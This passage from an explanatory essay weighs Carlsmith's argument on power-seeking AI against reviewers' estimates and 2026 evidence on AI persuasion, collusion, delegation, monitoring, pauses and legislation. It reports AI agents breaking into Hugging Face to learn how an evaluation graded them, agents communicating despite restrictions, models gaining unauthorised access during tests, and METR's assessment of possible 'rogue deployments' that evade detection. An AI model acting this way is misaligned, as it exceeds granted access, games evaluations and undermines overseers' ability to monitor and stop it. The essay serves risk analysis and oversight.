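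Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument sets many requirements for catastrophe, and suggested that survival is the outcome with many requirements. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gave these requirements probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would multiply them to get a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

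Carlsmith found this helpful but objected that survival might not require all three conditions. The probability that all three hold is 0.225. If humanity is sure to survive in that case and has a 40 per cent chance otherwise, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40, or about 54 per cent, rather than 22.5 per cent. Estimates based on a list of requirements, whether for survival or for catastrophe, therefore depend on each item being necessary.

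Lifland made a related objection that applies more directly to scenarios with many AIs. He thought Carlsmith's premises encourage people to ask whether some particular group of AIs will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether humanity will reach a state in which nobody deploys such AIs any more. He compared this to looking for positions in a board game from which a player is likely to win. Until humanity reaches that state, each new developer adds another chance of failure, and a risk that looks small in any single year can become large over decades.

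Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought that estimating humanity's chance of a good future would be too broad, because it would include human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one could exclude those and still ask which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe. Lifland's own figures multiplied to 30 per cent, and he estimated a 35 to 40 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

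The superforecasters' answers contain a similar discrepancy. Their combined figures for the six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which multiply to about 0.2 per cent. Their combined overall estimate was 1 per cent, about five times higher. They may have been allowing for the multi-stage fallacy, but Good Judgment's use of medians to combine the answers could also produce a gap, because the product of several medians is not generally the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might give a pair of premises 90 and 20 per cent, 20 and 90 per cent, and 20 and 20 per cent. The median for each premise would be 20 per cent, and the product of the two medians would be 4 per cent. But the forecasters' own products would be 18, 18 and 4 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

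Whichever explanation is right, 1 per cent is the better summary of what the superforecasters thought overall. It did not change Carlsmith's view much, because he had read some of their written arguments without being persuaded and was unsure how much weight to give forecasters' raw numbers on questions so far in the future, where their record is less proven.

### How the figures have aged

These estimates date from 2021 to 2023. Even then, Carlsmith called his numbers highly unstable, with a range from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* records that, a year after the report, he raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

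Much of the early disagreement concerned the first two premises, that people would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070 and would have strong incentives to do so. By late 2026, companies were competing to build ever more capable AI agents, and these premises looked much less doubtful. If both are simply taken as true and nothing else changes, Carlsmith's original figures give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

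or about 10 per cent. That this resembles his revised estimate is no evidence that he revised it for this reason.

The same adjustment sharply raises some reviewers' overall probabilities. Wallace had given the first premise only 10 per cent, and his overall probability rises from 2 to 21 per cent. Aschenbrenner's rises from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent and Garfinkel's from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. The superforecasters' rises only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, because they already thought the first two premises likely and doubted the later ones.

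Even this adjustment may be too small for anyone whose confidence in correction depended on advanced AI arriving late. Aschenbrenner expected the truly dangerous systems to come well after other very capable AIs, giving people more experience and better tools, and he called this an important part of his optimism. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070. For both of them, an early arrival should raise the probabilities of the later premises as well as the first. Someone who thinks correction depends mainly on competition between AIs has less reason to change the later probabilities.

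Other surveys asked about outcomes but not how they would come about. The median was 5 per cent in both a 2008 expert survey, which asked about extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, and a 2017 expert survey, which set no target date. The superforecasters also gave a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 per cent chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 per cent, more than double their estimate for Carlsmith's argument, perhaps because the question allowed another 130 years and did not require the catastrophe to happen in a particular way.

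The probability people give can depend as much on how the outcome is defined as on the deadline. In the spring of 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI took part in a structured debate with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic gave existential catastrophe 0.12 per cent, but gave about eight times as much, 1 per cent, to a broader category that included somewhat less extreme disasters. The groups were still far apart on the broader category, for which the worried participants' median was 32 per cent.

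## Experiments and deployed systems: AI influence and human correction

Most of the people who gave those probabilities had no widely used AI agents to observe. By 2026, researchers had run large experiments on whether AI can change people's minds, companies had handed much of their programming to it, and two leading developers had disclosed incidents in which their own systems broke into other organisations' computers. Researchers can now test some of the claims behind the weaker premises. The coalition version requires AIs that can win people over, the version with many misaligned systems requires AIs whose behaviour is correlated, and the gradual version requires people to keep handing over work and decisions. All three also require humans to fail to correct the problem in time.

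### Changing opinions

Language models can shift political opinions within minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes. Opinions moved 8.3 points further than in a control group when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points further when they told them to supply facts and evidence. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect.

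The results only modestly support the fear of a single AI with unmatched powers of persuasion. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about its audience never added more than 1. Training aimed at persuasion could have a larger effect. A small model that anyone can download went from about 6 points to 9 when a second program chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which made it roughly as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. If persuasive AI is this easy to make, many people and systems will have it, which fits scenarios with many AIs better than the classical scenario. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and misinformed people are less likely to notice that they are losing influence. The newest models in the experiments date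 from early 2025, so the results don't show the upper limit of what today's models can do.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and that about six minutes with an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is more than television-style advertisements usually achieve, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to listen,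 so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to ordinary campaigns, where people can close the window.

### From opinions to allies

An AI that needs human allies has to get people to act, and changing their opinions may not help much with that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

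The researchers found no correlation between an AI's effect on people's opinions and its effect on whether they signed a petition. In the second experiment, supplying facts was among the best ways to change people's minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The opinion changes came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

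This is closer to Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala, which already wanted the Aztecs defeated, than to an AI that can persuade anyone to do anything. An AI might do best by finding people who already want something it can provide. In the coalition version of the argument, the AI would then need less persuasive skill than one might think, but its partners will have firm aims of their own, which makes them harder to displace later.

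Signing a petition also requires very little of anyone. The experiments paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to hold people's attention without payment. AI also doesn't have a large lead over human persuaders on such tasks. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), charity appeals written by AI raised only slightly more money than those written by people.

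Secret recruitment would be much harder than collecting signatures, because anyone the AI approaches might report it. Suppose an AI needs five helpers, and 2 per cent of the people it approaches would agree while 1 per cent would expose it. It has to approach about 250 people, and the probability that nobody exposes it is 0.99^250, or about 8 per cent. If better persuasion raised the share who agree to 4 per cent, the AI would need to approach only 125 people, and the probability would rise to 0.99^125, or about 28 per cent. A moderate gain in persuasiveness could therefore greatly improve such a plot's chances and still leave it likely to fail. An AI that openly advises a government or company, as in Sotala's example of Google, would not have this problem.

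People also become harder to persuade when they distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and had less success with those who had reason to think it politically biased. Public knowledge that an AI had interests of its own might protect people in the same way. No experiment has asked anyone to help an AI gain power over other people, and none of the experiments discussed here measured influence that lasted for years.

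### Whether AI systems act together

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep prices high without agreeing to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which simple learning programs set the prices. Although the programs could not communicate, they learned to charge more than competing firms normally would and to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary cut of their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models given the job of setting prices also arrived at high ones.

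These experiments seem to weaken Tyler Cowen's expectation that AIs with different owners will check one another. Rivals can end up acting together because the same behaviour benefits all of them. But price collusion depends on repeated interaction. A seller who cuts prices this week can expect retaliation next week, whereas an AI that betrays its partners during a takeover may leave them unable to retaliate, as with Fearon's gunslingers. The programs were also doing what their owners would have wanted, at the expense of customers. That is a problem for competition law, but it isn't evidence that AIs share an interest against humans.

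AIs can also favour one another without any strategy. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on short descriptions, some written by people and some by AI. The models preferred the AI-written descriptions more often than a small group of human judges did. If AIs came to screen most job applications and make most purchases, people who wrote for themselves could lose out without anyone having planned it. This fits the theory of gradual disempowerment up to a point, but applicants can ask an AI to write their letters, so the preference may mostly favour people who use AI over people who don't.

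Events in 2026 provided more direct evidence of joint action. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This was misaligned power-seeking on a small scale, because the agents pursued a goal their designers had not intended and gained unintended access in the process. In other cases, OpenAI agents communicated with one another despite restrictions.

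All of these agents came from one company, so they are more like Sotala's group of AIs with the same maker and the same goals than a spontaneous alliance of rivals, and they were trying to get information about a test. The incident still makes it harder to treat the failures of different AI agents as independent. Hundreds of agents with the same flaw, working on the same task, are likely to succeed or fail together, and Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking in aggregate requires this kind of correlation.

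### Handing over work and decisions

AI companies have probably gone further than anyone else in using AI for their own work, but they still rely heavily on people. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Delegation to AI has evidently gone much further in writing code than in deciding what code to write. This may be changing quickly. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains.

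At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. The figure isn't directly comparable with Google's, because leading a task differs from making a code change without help.

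These numbers are relevant to the original premise as well as the weaker ones. AI that does most AI research might cause the fast takeoff that many critics of the classical argument consider unlikely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this possibility at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

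Outside the AI companies, call centres are an obvious place to look for AI replacing workers, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Some places have yet to see a decline. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association.

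A fall of 5.3 per cent in a little under three years is about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, employment would take about 35 years to halve, though employers may well cut jobs faster. A slow decline in one of the most exposed occupations is far from the nearly complete replacement that gradual disempowerment requires. The data support the claim that replacement can begin without any AI seeking power, but they don't measure whether governments and firms have come to depend less on people, which is what the theory predicts.

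In November 2026, a public dispute arose over whether people should also hand over decisions to AI. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta said humans should stay in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

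The distinction is clear for a single car. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined effect of millions of such tasks, none of which looks like governing, so Amodei's reply doesn't address their argument. But the dispute is poor evidence that people will give up control willingly, because some employees of one company favour doing so and no head of a leading AI company was willing to defend it publicly.

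### How soon people notice

Correction, as Carlsmith defines it, starts with noticing that something is wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of AI activity. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which the company discovered only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

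The incidents are weak evidence about Claude's goals, because its instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, while a configuration error had connected it to real systems. They are stronger evidence about detection. It took seven months to find an incident involving a model that had no evident reason to hide it, and a model that was trying to avoid discovery could be harder to catch. But the response fits how Carlsmith's corrective feedback loops are supposed to work, since the prospect of outside scrutiny led to the discovery, and the discovery led to a search more than 3,000 times larger.

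People can also notice an incident and misread it. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that the company later retreated from the letter, and that Amodei accepted it could have been handled better. Because such explanations may sometimes be correct, it is hard to reject the wrong ones.

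Once people have noticed, they have to be able to stop the system. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and end it.

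Both sides of the debate can use this conclusion. Critics of the classical argument predicted that misaligned AIs would at first be too weak to survive discovery, and this was apparently true in early 2026. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the period of easy correction may be short. The study also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR admits it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

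### Pausing, and what it costs

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed work on 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the company's second halt in three months; the first followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also just disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. It warned the agencies involved, though the incidents did not appear to have exposed non-public information.

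OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the changes that resulted from the pause. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and keeps testing the containment with its strongest models. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

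The weaker arguments must expect this kind of correction to fail, but here it worked. A company noticed a problem, stopped its most advanced work despite strong competition, and came back with better safeguards. This counts against any version of the argument in which developers simply ignore warnings. However, the September failure happened after an earlier pause that was supposed to deal with similar problems, which is what Carlsmith would expect if people repair particular faults without solving the underlying one. Nothing suggests that the models tried to prevent the halt, and a system that can stop a model in 35 seconds is no use against one that has already copied itself elsewhere.

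Safeguards also take resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this monitoring uses about a fifth of the company's computing power. Carlsmith would call this an alignment tax. A competitor with the same total computing power but no such monitoring has 100 units for every 80 that OpenAI can use for other things. A rich company with a clear lead may be able to accept that disadvantage, but it is harder to accept when several companies are about equally advanced, as in the scenarios without a decisive advantage.

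Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's first halt. It argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended that change, which is also on Calvin's list, as necessary for flexibility. By December OpenAI was asking for common rules, because a company that holds back alone may lose ground to competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its plan to require developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed thresholds. The plan doesn't yet specify where the first threshold would be or how to pass it.

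### Safe because of safeguards, or because of weakness?

Correction that works today may not work on more capable systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that people would prevent catastrophic harm. The reassurance therefore comes mostly from the claim that the models are either not badly misaligned or not capable enough to hide it, and less from people's ability to contain a badly misaligned model.

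In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

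METR's judgement is probably the most important evidence on correction from 2026, because it separates two explanations for the absence of catastrophes so far. One is that safeguards catch misaligned behaviour, which would be some reason for confidence in correction. The other, which METR's judgement favours, is that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, in which case the record will stop being reassuring as soon as they improve. Correction could still work, since safeguards may improve along with capabilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should document why a training run is safe before they continue it, but OpenAI calls full safety cases, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, an aspiration.

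### Governments

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and the pause doesn't bind anyone else. Governments could change this, and American legislators responded to the year's incidents fairly quickly. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

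The proposals differ in how early they would intervene. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, announced the original bill in July with sponsors from both parties. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the original version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. None of the December proposals would override stronger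 state laws.

Legal definitions will determine which kinds of failure these laws can correct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier federal draft with laws in California and New York. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident. That definition covers something like the classical takeover but would miss the accumulation of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes. The federal draft had no such restriction, but its list of critical safety incidents left out one kind that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developers to escape their control. Such deception might be the earliest warning of the influence-seeking systems that Christiano fears.

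None of the three proposals was law in early December. President Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China, though he and President Xi had agreed to share information about AI dangers. Carlsmith and Soares expected this kind of competitive pressure to weaken the response to warnings. Still, three serious bills appeared within months of the first widely reported incidents, none of which killed anyone. Governments responded much more slowly to climate change. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in mid-2028.
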